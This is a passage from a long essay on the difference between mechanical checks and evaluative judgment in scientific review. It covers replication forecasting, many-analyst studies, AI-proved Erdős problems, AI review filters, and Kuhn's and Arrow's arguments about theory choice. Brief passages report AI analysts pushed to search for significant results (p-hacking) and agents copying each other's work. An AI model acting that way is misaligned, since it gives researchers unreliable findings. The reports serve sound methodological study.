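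Even a successful replication would not solve the truthfulness team's problem. A second team could train the same model, ask it 500 new questions, count declined questions as true, and see the falsehood rate fall from 24% to 12% again.

### Predicting which findings will hold up

SCORE was originally meant to avoid much of this labor. Adam Russell, the DARPA program manager who conceived it, hoped that AI systems could give each finding something like a credit score, so that policymakers would know which to trust without waiting for a replication.

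Three teams built systems to assess whether research claims would replicate. One set up a market in which software bots traded on whether a claim would replicate. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that the systems matched the overall distribution of human experts' judgments modestly well. A system can do that without identifying which claims will replicate, and these systems "failed to discriminate between replicable and non-replicable claims."

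The experts did better. SCORE collected their forecasts through structured group discussion and prediction markets, and they were right about 76% and 78% of the time, respectively. Guessing would have been right about half the time, since about half of the claims replicated. The experts' figures come from the best-performing metric for each method, so they may somewhat overstate their accuracy.

The Center for Open Science then opened the problem to outside teams. Its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) describes the first round, in which ten teams estimated the probability that each of 132 SCORE claims would replicate. The teams received each claim's wording, details of the article, and statistics such as the effect size and p-value where available. They could use any automated method, including language models.

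The organizers graded the forecasts with the Brier score,

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where N is the number of claims, pᵢ is the predicted probability for claim i, and oᵢ is 1 if that claim replicated and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the sum if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it doesn't. Somebody who knows nothing and answers 0.5 every time always scores 0.25. None of the ten teams beat that.

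For the second round, the organizers released the first round's outcomes so that the teams could train on them. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* reports that all 15 teams scored below 0.25 on 130 new claims. About 78% of the claims the teams rated in the top fifth replicated, compared with 33% of those in the bottom fifth. In the first round, the gap had been four percentage points. The organizers still wanted scores consistently below 0.20 before they would consider automated prediction a workable answer to the shortage of reviewers.

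Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that only 8 of 15 teams beat the baseline in the last round, which used claims from a separate replication project on health behavior. The claims the systems ranked higher still replicated more often (61% of the top fifth and 29% of the bottom fifth), but the systems were overconfident about the claims they rated most likely to replicate. Part of the reason may be that 46% of the claims replicated, down from 55%, and the teams had trained on the earlier outcomes. With only 41 claims, bad luck is also possible.

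The systems did pick up a real signal, which the earlier SCORE systems had not, but they had trouble generalizing it to new material. The published comparisons also use each team's best set of predictions, chosen after the outcomes were known, so a user who had to pick one in advance would probably do worse. Even a system with a perfect score would predict only whether a result appears again, not whether its authors understood it.

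### Could someone write these judgments down as checks?

Perhaps none of this differs in kind from mechanical checking, and judgment is just the name for checks that nobody has written yet. Only unusually attentive readers used to recalculate p-values, and now statcheck does it. Now that someone has noticed the declined questions, anyone can write a rule that teams must report them separately, and a program can enforce it. Bean and colleagues have turned their recommendations into a checklist, and a computer can calculate all of Desai and colleagues' correlations.

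A rule for reporting declined questions would be an improvement, and following it would take no judgment. But whoever writes a rule for scoring them has to choose between the rows of the table at the start of this section, and so decide what truthfulness is. The program that then applies the rule repeats that decision without testing it. One rule would not be enough, either. A team that can no longer gain from declined questions might train a model to answer so vaguely that nothing it says is quite false, and someone would have to notice that this, too, was not what people meant by truthfulness.

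Written questions also don't guarantee consistent answers. In the benchmark review, a second expert independently assessed 46 of the papers using the same 30 multiple-choice questions. Average agreement between the two assessments was 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Clearer wording might raise that figure, but when a definition is contested, clearer wording often means choosing one of the competing definitions.

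Generalization is hard to check mechanically for another reason. A team could write down a complete procedure in advance: apply the training method to ten other models, ask each one 500 new questions, and count the result as general if the falsehood rate falls in at least eight. Any competent person could follow it, but it wouldn't be a mechanical check of the original paper, because the outcome depends on how ten other models behave, which no one can learn by inspecting the original artifacts.

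Someone also has to choose the ten models and the questions. Hullman (2026) notes in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* that a result which holds across several datasets may reflect a real capability or a metric that rewards superficial behavior. If all ten models learned to decline half of the questions, the falsehood count would fall in all of them, and the result would hold across models but reflect their declining to answer.

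## Judging whether a result answers the right question and matters

A result can rest on a valid measure and hold for other models, yet still be of no use to the reader. In the truthfulness example, even with a perfect count of the model's falsehoods, the hospital wouldn't know whether its staff will end up with fewer false beliefs.

### The right answer to the wrong problem

Statistics students learn early about two kinds of error: finding an effect that isn't there, and missing one that is. In *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, Kimball (1957) added a third, which he defined as "giving the right answer to the wrong problem." He worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and took most of his examples from his own consulting.

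In one case, a researcher phoned a statistician to ask how to test whether two correlations were equal. The statistician named the usual method, which is correct when the correlations come from separate sets of observations. The two men later met at a seminar, where the statistician learned that both correlations came from the same observations and had a variable in common, which called for a different test. Neither man had wanted to take the time to find out what the other was doing.

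Another of Kimball's cases looks more like a measurement problem. A geneticist wanted to compare how quickly mutations increase with the dose of gamma rays and with the dose of neutrons. About 7% of the radiation in his neutron experiment was really gamma rays, so he reduced the neutron doses by 7% and asked a statistician to compare the two rates. But the mutations he had counted still included those the gamma rays had caused. If the true rates are b_n for neutrons and b_g for gamma rays, a total dose w produces 0.93w × b_n + 0.07w × b_g extra mutations. Dividing by the corrected dose, 0.93w, gives

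b_n + 0.075 b_g.

So the statistician had compared gamma rays with a mixture of neutrons and gamma rays.

Better instruments would not have helped, since the same calculation on perfectly recorded doses and mutations gives the same mixture. Asking whether a better measure would fix the problem is a rough way to tell poor measurement from a wrong question, since a better measure only makes the answer to a wrong question more exact. Some faults fit both descriptions. The truthfulness team's count is a poor measure of truthfulness but an exact count of the falsehoods the model stated, so the team could change either the measure or the claim.

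Kimball blamed poor communication and thought that a patient consultant who kept asking questions could avoid most of these errors. *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* blames the statisticians more directly, for replacing the researcher's question with one that is easier to handle mathematically. Asking more questions does little to prevent that, or to help the reader of a published paper, who usually has nobody to ask.

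### Twenty-nine teams and one question about red cards

A question can also be flawed because it has more than one meaning. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 61 analysts in 29 teams whether soccer players with dark skin are more likely than players with light skin to receive red cards, which send a player off the field. All the teams had the same data on 2,053 players in the top English, French, German and Spanish leagues and the 3,147 referees they had encountered.

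The teams' results were converted to a common scale, the odds ratio, which is the odds of a red card for a player with very dark skin divided by the odds for a player with very light skin. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, nine found no significant effect, and none found one in the opposite direction.

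The range of estimates and the count of significant results both somewhat exaggerate how much the teams' findings differed. The highest estimate, 2.93, had a 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.11 to 78.66, so that team learned almost nothing about the size of the effect. The next highest, 2.88, was also very uncertain, and the third highest was only 1.71. One team's estimate of 1.03 was statistically significant while another's estimate of 1.28 was not, because the interval around 1.28 was much wider.

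Even so, the teams analyzed the data very differently. They adjusted for 21 different combinations of other variables, called covariates. Twenty teams adjusted for the player's position, and three adjusted only for the number of games.

The choice changes which question the analysis answers. Suppose that defenders get six red cards per 1,000 games and forwards get three, regardless of skin tone. Players with dark skin play 60% of their games in defense, and players with light skin play 40%. The players with dark skin will then get 4.8 red cards per 1,000 games and the others 4.2. An analyst who compares these totals finds a difference of 14%, while an analyst who compares defenders with defenders and forwards with forwards finds none. Both are right, because the first is describing who gets red cards and the second is examining whether referees treat similar players differently.

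Some of the teams' other choices look more like errors. One team mistook the referee's country for the country of the player's league. Six teams adjusted for the number of goals a player had scored. This is hard to defend on either reading, because a red card can affect the variable they are holding constant by leaving the player less time to score.

Other choices are harder to classify. The data gave each player's club and league at the time of collection, but many of the red cards dated from earlier, when the player may have played elsewhere. One team leader found that adjusting for club and league might explain why some teams had found no effect. The organizers asked the ten teams that had used these variables to rerun their models without them, then let each team decide which version to keep.

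If mistakes explained most of the spread, results should have been more consistent among analysts with more expertise, or among analyses that other teams rated highly. Silberzahn and colleagues found that neither expertise nor the ratings accounted for the variation. This is some evidence against mistakes as the main cause, but it is not very strong, since the raters may have read the question differently from the teams they rated.

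Hullman argues that the spread of results can be interpreted only if the analyses share an estimand, the exact quantity they are meant to estimate. She also warns against reading the share of analyses that agree as the probability that a claim is true, because the analyses are not a random sample of any population. For example, if 20 of 29 teams find an effect, that does not mean the effect has a 69% chance of being real.

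Silberzahn and colleagues acknowledge that the data could show how strongly skin tone and red cards are related, but not why. Somebody who cites the median of 1.31 as proof that referees are biased would be making Kimball's error, because the number is calculated correctly but answers a different question.

### 150 AI agents and the volume of trading

AI systems make this kind of experiment easy to repeat. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 coding agents running on Anthropic's Claude models the same record of trades and price quotes for a large stock-market fund from 2015 to 2024. Each agent tested six hypotheses in isolation, because agents in earlier trial runs had found and copied each other's work.

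One hypothesis concerned trading volume. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it grew 6.1% a year, while agents that measured it in shares found that it shrank 4.6% a year. These findings are compatible. If people trade 100 shares at $10 one year and 90 shares at $12 the next, the share volume falls by 10% and the dollar volume rises by 8%.

Whether the agents measured trading in dollars or shares accounted for 95% of the variation in their estimates. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the estimates, was 10.69 percentage points across all agents but at most 0.25 points among agents that had made the same choice, so they barely disagreed about the data. An exchange that charges a fee per share would want the number of shares, while somebody studying how much money moves through the market would want dollars.

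Agents that agreed on the question sometimes still reached different answers. For the realized spread, roughly what a dealer keeps from a trade after the price has moved, the most influential choice explained only 14% of the variation. Among agents that made the same choice, estimates still had interquartile ranges of 1.26 to 3.26 points.

The hypothesis about market efficiency is more debatable. Many agents measured efficiency by autocorrelation, the extent to which one price change predicts the next. Those that ignored the sign of the autocorrelation typically found a rise of 1.6% a year, and those that kept it found a fall of 0.6%. Gao and Xiao treat both calculations as defensible, but keeping the sign is arguably a mistake. Past price changes should not predict future ones in an efficient market, so efficiency depends on how close the autocorrelation is to zero. A fall from 0.06 to 0.02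 means the market has become less predictable, but a fall from −0.02 to −0.06 means it has become more predictable, so an agent that reports only the fall has not shown whether the market became more efficient.

The agents did not settle such matters by criticizing each other. After a round of written AI peer review, 42% of them changed a measure, but the spread of results stayed almost the same. Gao and Xiao then showed them the five top-rated reports. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao attributed the switching to imitation. They tried only one round of review with simple instructions, so a better-designed exchange might work.

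Agreement among agents can also hide the problem. When Gao and Xiao gave the task to 35 agents running on OpenAI models, 34 of them measured volume in shares. Someone who had used only those agents would have seen a fairly consistent answer and might never have thought of measuring volume in dollars.

Gao and Xiao had agents test alternative analyses of ten papers from a management journal. In one paper, the main conclusion held in 58% of the acceptable analyses that used the paper's definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those that used another definition. A reader has to decide which outcome they care about before they can decide whether to believe that conclusion.

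### Proofs of statements nobody had in mind

Even in mathematics, where a formal statement has only one meaning, a result can answer the wrong question, because someone has to write the statement. Suppose people want to know whether any whole number is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways. One example is 1729, which is 1³ + 12³ and also 9³ + 10³. If the formal version doesn't rule out changing the order of the cubes, then 9 qualifies too, because it is 1³ + 2³ and also 2³ + 1³. A proof assistant will accept the proof about 9 because it is a correct proof of the statement as written.

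Something similar happened with one of the many open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which other mathematicians collect on a website. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that on January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic that works in the proof assistant Lean. The website's wording of the problem was vague at the time, and it was unclear whether Aristotle had settled the version Erdős meant. Further work with another AI model, GPT-5.2 Pro, led to a new formal proof from Aristotle on January 6, and mathematicians then accepted that AI had fully solved the problem.

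A proof assistant can't determine which version of a problem its author intended. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, points out that proving a weakened version of a conjecture does not settle the intended one. Erdős died in 1996, so mathematicians have to infer what he meant, partly from what would have been worth asking. If one reading has an obvious answer, he probably had another in mind. A theorem about the unintended reading is still true and may be useful, but it doesn't solve his problem.

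It is hard to say how often a sound proof proves the wrong statement. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a large attempt by Google DeepMind to solve Erdős problems with AI, in which graders found only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions "meaningfully correct." It suggests that complete Lean proofs would solve this problem. They would catch any candidate with a faulty step, but a sound proof of the wrong statement would still pass, and the 6.5% figure doesn't show how many of the other candidates failed in each way.

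People can at least examine the statement before anyone tries to prove it, when they don't yet have a proof they would like to accept. *From Solvers to Research* describes the Formal Conjectures collection, which supports this by providing open problems already written in Lean and tracking their versions.

### When one line of instructions does the same job

Suppose the truthfulness team corrects its paper to claim only that training halved the number of falsehoods and that the model did this by declining half the questions. Tests on other models give the same result. A colleague then adds one line to the untrained model's instructions, telling it to say "I don't know" when it is unsure.

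| Model | Questions declined | Falsehoods | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 120 | 380 |
| Trained | 250 | 60 | 190 |
| Untrained, with the instruction | 250 | 60 | 190 |

The team's result is as valid as before, since training does remove 60 falsehoods compared with doing nothing. But the hospital has other options, so it needs to know whether training removes more falsehoods than the cheapest alternative, and on these figures it doesn't.

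The paper adds little for someone who only wants fewer falsehoods, but other readers may still want the result. A company whose customers can delete the instruction might prefer a model that declines questions without it, and a researcher who studies how training changes a model's behavior might not care that an easier method gives the same totals. The two versions may also decline different questions, which could matter to a hospital if one declines mostly questions about drug doses.

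### What significance consists of

The colleague's test made the paper less important without making it any less true, so significance must depend on something besides validity. In *The Republic of Science*, Michael Polanyi (1962), a chemist who turned to philosophy, lists three criteria he thought scientists use to judge scientific merit: plausibility, scientific value and originality.

A result is plausible if it is believable given what scientists already know. Polanyi's example is a set of simple experiments that Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published in 1947. They appeared to show that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire pass on energies of up to a hundred electron volts, which would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiments, but none of them believed the result or thought the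 experiments worth repeating. Polanyi thought they missed nothing by ignoring it.

Scientific value has three parts: accuracy, systematic importance (how much else the result bears on) and the intrinsic interest of the subject. Polanyi thought that living things are much more interesting than the objects physicists study, but that physics makes up for this with its accuracy and the breadth of its theories.

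Originality is the degree of surprise a discovery should cause among scientists. A discovery can be original without having much systematic importance. Polanyi considered the discovery of Neptune very daring and ingenious, but thought it had no great consequences for the rest of science.

By these criteria, the colleague's test doesn't change the truthfulness paper's plausibility or accuracy, or how interesting its subject is. It mostly reduces the paper's originality, because few people will be surprised that training can do what a single sentence can do. It may also reduce the paper's systematic importance, if other researchers had hoped to build on the method.

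Polanyi doesn't say how to weigh accuracy against surprise, so two reviewers could agree on every criterion and still rank two papers differently. His list also omits practical usefulness, the only thing the hospital wants, because he thought that trying to steer science toward public welfare was impossible and "indeed nonsensical." Anyone who disagrees and adds usefulness to the list will have to decide whose welfare counts.

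The criteria also require more knowledge than any one person has. Polanyi accepted that no scientist understands more than a tiny part of science, but thought each can judge work in neighboring fields. These areas of competence overlap, so a common standard can spread from one field to the next until it covers subjects as far apart as astronomy and medicine. He called the result scientific opinion. It determines who gets posts and grants, and he conceded that it can be wrong and can suppress good work for a time.

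### Results whose importance people recognized late

If scientific opinion can be wrong about a result's importance, then importance must be something other than opinion. It might be a property of the result itself, as accuracy is, or a relation between the result and a field at a particular time.

Nicolaus Copernicus published his sun-centered model of the solar system in 1543. As Hullman notes, it was simpler than the earth-centered models but at first less accurate and less consistent. It became more accurate than they were only after further development. By Polanyi's criteria, it would have done badly on accuracy and plausibility but very well on originality.

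If importance belongs to the result itself, Copernicus's model was already important in 1543, and the astronomers who dismissed it failed to notice. This fits the way people talk about importance being recognized late, which implies that it was there earlier. But nothing in Copernicus's book determined what later astronomers would do with it. If nobody had improved the model, the same book would have remained a worse way of predicting where the planets would be. This view also has trouble explaining why the truthfulness paper seems to have become less important although its text hasn't changed.

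If importance is a relation to a field at a time, the truthfulness paper is easy to explain, because the field now has a method that needs fewer resources. Copernicus's model is harder to explain, because it would have been unimportant in 1543 and become important later, so the astronomers who dismissed it would have been right at the time. And if the relation is just what the field thinks of the result, a field could never overlook an important result.

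The relational view works better if a result's importance depends on what a field could do with it, rather than on what the field's members think of it. Astronomers in 1543 could then be wrong about the importance of Copernicus's model, because it could help answer their questions in ways they had not foreseen. The truthfulness paper matters less because it adds less to what people could do without it. A hospital choosing a model today doesn't need to know whether the colleague lowered the paper's importance or discovered that it had always been low, but the answer is unclear, since the instruction would have worked before anyone tried it.

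On this view, judging the importance of a new result is partly forecasting, and some of the evidence doesn't exist yet. Citation counts can't supply that evidence, because they reflect only what a field has done with a result so far.

People also chose Copernicus as an example because his model turned out well. Most models that start out less accurate than their rivals probably stay that way, and people rarely write about them. Like Copernicus's model, Rayleigh's experiments were original and conflicted with what scientists believed at the time. The physicists who ignored them had to rely on their knowledge of how atoms behave, because they couldn't know about later developments.

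## Whether the line between checking and judging is sharp

Anyone can repeat the division of 60 by 500, but nobody could repeat step by step the reasoning of the physicists who dismissed Rayleigh's experiments, because they followed no written procedure. Most scrutiny is harder to classify than these two examples. Someone has to choose the statistical test, the tolerance and the claims to trace before a mechanical check can begin, so every check involves judgments. People can also turn judgments into checks by writing rubrics or choosing a proxy, an observable signal that stands in for a quality they cannot observe directly. If both happen all the time, there may be no real distinction between checking and judging.

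### The judgments inside a check

In the truthfulness example, the checker compared the two falsehood rates and got z ≈ 4.9. Anyone who uses the same formula will get the same figure. But the formula is meant for two separate sets of questions, and the team asked the same 500 questions twice. The checker should have used a paired test, which is based on how the answer to each question changed.

The usual choice is McNemar's test. If b is the number of questions the model answered falsely only before training, and c is the number it answered falsely only afterwards, then

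z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

The test counts only the questions the model answered falsely the first time but not the second (b), or the second time but not the first (c). The reported totals of 120 and 60 falsehoods fix b − c at 60, but not b + c, which also affects z. If all 60 of the later falsehoods were on questions the model had also answered falsely before, b is 60, c is 0 and z is about 7.7. If none of them were, b is 120, c is 60 and z is about 4.5. The checker has to compare the answers question by question to find z.

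The choice of test matters little here, because even a z of 4.5 would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times. With a smaller effect, the choice could decide whether the result is significant. If falsehoods had fallen from 60 to 45, the ordinary test would give z ≈ 1.5, which is not significant. If the training had produced that same drop by removing 20 falsehoods and adding 5, the paired test would give a significant z of 3. A program like statcheck would pass either version, since each p-value would match its test statistic.

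A programmer could write a rule that requires the paired test whenever the same question numbers appear in both rounds. The rule would catch this mistake but not others. McNemar's test treats the 500 questions as independent. If the team wrote ten questions on each of 50 topics, a model that learned about one topic might improve on all ten of its questions, and the data would contain less evidence than 500 unrelated questions would. Someone would have to decide how similar two questions must be to count as one topic.

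The paired test also can't be applied until someone decides how to treat the declined questions. If the training only withheld half of the answers at random, the model answered 250 questions both times and gave the same 60 false answers each time. On those questions b and c are both zero, so there is no change to test.

Choosing a good procedure for a recalculation can take as much judgment as anything else in science, but once the procedure is fixed, the checker's views no longer affect the outcome. People can also argue about a rule before they know which papers will fail it, and a reader who dislikes the rule can substitute another. For example, someone who thinks 15% is too generous a tolerance for an approximate reproduction can apply 5% to the same reruns. It is much harder to change one assumption behind a reviewer's impression and work out what the reviewer would then have concluded.

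### Integrity filters and epistemic filters

Reviewers have a practical reason to want more rules. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), a blog post about her paper on AI review, Hullman reports that the journal TMLR used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives that many every 19. ACL, a conference on language technology, received more than 17,000 papers in its latest submission cycle, up from about 10,000 in the previous one. Overloaded reviewers make noisier decisions, which gives authors more reason to submit sloppy work and hope for luck.

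Her paper separates two uses of automated checks. Integrity filtering looks for basic signs that a work is genuine, such as real citations, unplagiarized text, and code that produces the reported results. Passing is necessary for a sound paper but far from sufficient. Epistemic filtering uses detectable signals to estimate how good the science is, and then to rank papers, reject them, or decide which ones people will read.

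Whether a test is mechanical is a separate question from whether it is used as an epistemic filter. A program can determine whether a reported p-value is below 0.05. That test becomes an epistemic filter when a journal treats a pass as a sign of quality. The test is still mechanical, but concluding from it that a paper deserves a reviewer's time is a judgment.

Hullman argues that people who build AI review tools often take that step without defending it. She gathered 40 recent papers on AI and scientific evaluation, using an AI-assisted search and citation tracing, and kept the 23 that explicitly connected a detectable signal with some dimension of research quality. Some signals concern whether results can be verified, such as whether they can be reproduced from the code or from the methods section alone, and whether each claim traces to evidence. Others concern stability under new data,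 different analyses or repeated runs of an AI analyst. The rest include statistical significance, preregistration (publishing an analysis plan before collecting the data), novelty, and coverage of earlier literature. She thinks the papers tend to show that AI can detect a signal, then make bold claims about its value. Because she selected for papers that make this connection, the survey can't show how common the practice is among researchers in general.

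### What a pass rate measures

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every reasonable combination of analysis choices and report all the results. The share of these analyses that support a claim is one popular proxy, but Hullman warns that it is not the chance that the claim is true. The share can change depending on which choices the researchers include.

The truthfulness team had three ways to count. One showed an improvement, one showed no change and one showed the model getting worse, so the claim held in one analysis out of three. If the team split the favorable count into six versions, each with a slightly different rule for marking borderline answers, and all six showed an improvement, the claim would hold in six analyses out of eight, or 75%. Nobody would have learned anything new about the model. The other two analyses also measure something different from these six, so the 75%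 combines answers to different questions.

Replication rates have a similar problem. A real effect will fail to replicate about seven times in ten if the studies are so small that each has only a 30% chance of detecting it. A false claim can also replicate almost every time. If a model's training data included the test questions, it will beat its rivals whenever anybody repeats the test, even if it is no more capable than they are. Hullman cites simulations by Devezer and colleagues in which false effects replicated often because measurement errors were much larger than the variation between samples.

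A proxy may still help with some decisions. Hullman works through an example using a statistical model that other researchers fitted to 100 psychology replication studies. An imaginary reviewer must decide whether to flag a result as fragile, and may learn whether it was statistically significant, whether an exact replication succeeded, or both. In one version, a result counts as sound if its signal-to-noise ratio (the true effect divided by the typical error in estimating it) is at least 2.8, which gives a study an 80% chance of detecting the effect. In the other, a result counts as sound if the study got the direction of the effect right.

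| What the reviewer learns | Correct decisions about signal-to-noise | Correct decisions about direction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 79.4% | 78.3% |
| Statistical significance | 84.3% | 78.3% |
| Replication outcome | 86.2% | 78.3% |
| Both | 92.5% | 78.3% |

Without any signals, the reviewer does best on the first task by flagging every result, because only 20.6% have a high enough ratio. The signals help the reviewer pick out the exceptions. On the second task, the reviewer does best by flagging nothing, with or without the signals, because even a result that was not statistically significant and failed to replicate is at least as likely to have the right direction as the wrong one.

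These figures assume that a missed problem and a false alarm are equally bad. If missing a wrong direction were much worse, the signals might affect the decision. The model also leaves out flaws that an exact replication would repeat, such as a bad measure, so it makes both proxies look better than they are. But it supports Hullman's main point that a signal's value depends on the decision it is used to make. She asks designers of review tools to state at least what their signal is supposed to indicate, which decision it should inform, and how it could mislead. These statements would not settle whether a filter is good, but they would give people specific claims to dispute.

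### The case for filtering anyway

The people who propose these filters are responding to a real danger, which is that AI makes it easy to try many analyses and report only the one that worked. Hullman describes experiments by Bertran and colleagues in which capitalized instructions to support a hypothesis led AI analysts to search aggressively for statistically significant results. The same researchers call robustness "a core criterion for trustworthy conclusions." Fishman and Sekeres, whose model Hullman also describes, calculate that a typical economics paper, which has roughly 50 robustness checks, would now need about 7,000 to keep false discoveries at the old rate.

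This reply is partly persuasive, because a selected result is less likely to survive a large set of checks that its authors did not choose. But someone still has to list 7,000 sensible analyses. Fishman and Sekeres also assume in their model that true results are more likely than false ones to pass each check, and that assumption fails when every analysis uses the same bad measure.

Proposers also say that people will make the final decision, using the automated results as information. Hullman doubts that this is enough. If the designers of a tool can't say what a flag means, a busy reviewer probably can't either, and studies of AI-assisted decisions show that people often rely too heavily on a system's output. A shared list of flags can also make reviewers miss the same things. If each of three reviewers has a 70% chance of missing a flaw and they work independently, all three will miss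 it about 34% of the time. If they all rely on one summary that has a 70% chance of omitting the flaw, the chance that all three miss it rises to 70%.

Hullman's argument doesn't establish that conferences would do better without filters. Without them, conferences would still depend on overloaded reviewers, and reviewers in the trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira summarize missed most of the errors planted in manuscripts. She does not call for a ban, and she rejects a proposal by Baumann and colleagues to stop using AI reviews until someone shows that authors can't game them, because she thinks authors can game any review based on proxies. A conference could test a filter on a random half of its submissions, but that would mostly show how the filter treats papers that authors wrote before they knew about it.

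### How authors adapt to a filter

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom (1991) explain why rewarding a measurable part of a job can backfire. An employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. If pay depends on the measured tasks, a sensible worker shifts time toward them and away from the rest. Their model can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives, since a bonus would get more of the measured work done but less of everything else.

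The truthfulness team might face the same choice. It has ten weeks before a deadline and can spend them on robustness checks or on reading the model's replies to see what the falsehood count includes. At first, a week of either raises the chance of acceptance by two percentage points, so the team splits its time equally. Then the conference introduces a robustness filter, and a week of checks now adds four points while a week of reading adds only one. An equal split would add 25 points, but ten weeks of checks would add 40, so the team spends all its time on checks. The paper becomes more robust by the conference's standard, but nobody finds the 250 questions the model declined to answer.

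This can happen even when the team runs every check honestly and sincerely believes that the paper has improved. Hullman expects authors to neglect work that is hard to detect automatically, including better theory and the choice of what to estimate. *Rigor in AI* (2025) makes a related complaint that common ideas of rigor in AI research may not require anyone to show that a benchmark measures what it is supposed to. A filter built on those ideas would reward papers that leave this out.

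How much effort a team shifts to the checks depends on how long they take. If an AI system can run thousands of robustness checks overnight, the team may still have almost ten weeks for reading. A filter would then distort its work less than Hullman fears, although it might give reviewers less information, since more papers would pass. Her argument here rests mainly on economic theory, not on observations of how authors respond to AI review. Human reviewers create similar incentives whenever they reward a familiar sign of rigor, but authors can aim more precisely at a published rule that applies to everyone.

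### Kuhn on shared criteria

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave a reason to doubt that better proxies would let a program judge research, even if scientists could agree on everything that makes research good, measure it all, and have the program combine the scores. His reason doesn't depend on gaming or bad measurement.

Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, names five standard criteria for a scientific theory. It should be accurate, consistent both internally and with other accepted theories, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful, meaning that it leads to new findings. Kuhn thought scientists do share these criteria and should, but he claimed that two scientists can accept all five, look at the same evidence and reasonably choose different theories.

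One reason is that the criteria are imprecise. Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's in one sense, because it needed one circle per planet instead of two to explain the broad features of planetary motion. But calculating where a planet would be on a given night, which was what astronomers did for a living, took about as much work in either system.

The criteria also conflict. Consistency favored Ptolemy, because the physics of the time used a stationary earth to explain why stones fall and how water pumps work. Even accuracy alone can favor different theories in different respects. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which chemists had hardly tried to do with the older phlogiston theory. But the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble each other more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which of these facts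 mattered more before they could choose the more accurate theory.

Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that Kuhn thought there were too many acceptable rules for choosing a theory, not that there were none. The rules give different weights to the criteria, and Kuhn saw no neutral way to pick one. An ambiguous criterion leads to the same problem. A scientist can split simplicity into "fewer circles" and "less calculation," which are both clear, but must then decide how much weight to give each.

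In statistics, analysts often compare models with a score that improves with a closer fit to the data and worsens with each extra parameter, an adjustable number in the model. The penalty for each extra parameter is 2 points under the Akaike information criterion. Under the Bayesian information criterion, it is the natural logarithm of the number of observations, or about 6.2 points for 500 observations. If one more parameter improves the fit by 4 points on the same scale, an analyst would keep it under the Akaike criterion and drop it under the Bayesian one. A computer can apply either criterion, but the choice between them depends on the purpose of the analysis. Statisticians often prefer the Akaike criterion for making predictions and the Bayesian criterion for identifying the true model.

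Kuhn's critics object that he made the weights sound too much like matters of taste. John Norton, a philosopher of science, argues in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* that calling the criteria "values" suggests scientists choose them freely. Two people can hold opposite values without either being mistaken. But suppose a physicist favors simple theories because they have usually made better predictions in that field. That reason is a factual claim, and a colleague who gives simplicity no weight may be wrong about it.

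This objection does more to weaken Kuhn's conclusion than to support automating the choice. If some weights are better than others, people can look for evidence about them, but that evidence will come from the history of the field, not from the paper under review. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, also holds that the norms of scientific method should be reliable ways of reaching the truth, and considers Kuhn's values ungrounded. But he accepts that scientists still need judgment to decide which norms are relevant and how much each matters.

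Okasha raises a more radical possibility, that no acceptable rule exists at all. He treats each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories. Imagine that accuracy ranks three theories A, B, C, simplicity ranks them B, C, A, and scope ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three criteria prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so a majority vote goes in a circle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble is not limited to majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can do all of the following:

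- accept every possible combination of rankings
- follow the criteria whenever they all agree
- compare two options using only how the criteria rank those two
- prevent any single criterion from always getting its way

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. Okasha prefers to avoid it by using more information, such as how much more accurate one theory is than another, an approach he takes from the economist Amartya Sen. The two statistical rules do something like this, because they set how much better a theory must fit the data to justify a given loss of simplicity. But they set different amounts, which is Kuhn's original problem.

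Kuhn was writing about theories, while reviewers mostly assess single results. The problem is at least as serious for reviewers, because they also have to weigh originality and usefulness, and it is less clear that correct weights exist for these. A conference can still adopt a scoring formula. Checking whether a paper scores at least 70 points would then be mechanical, but the conference would have to defend the formula before anyone could treat the score as a measure of quality.

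A shared formula could also do harm, even if it were reasonable. If everyone had given accuracy the same decisive weight, nobody would have worked on Copernicus's system long enough to improve it. Kuhn notes that Johannes Kepler's revision came more than sixty years after Copernicus died.

### Mechanical and automated are different things

A conference that runs its formula on a computer has automated a judgment, and it is easy to mistake the result for a mechanical check. "Automated" describes who or what does the work. "Mechanical" describes how the work determines the outcome. The two can occur in any combination:

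| | Done by a person | Done by a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical check | A reader divides 60 by 500 to confirm the reported 12% | Statcheck recalculates a p-value |
| Evaluative judgment | A reviewer decides whether declining to answer counts as truthful | A language model rates a paper's importance from 1 to 10 |

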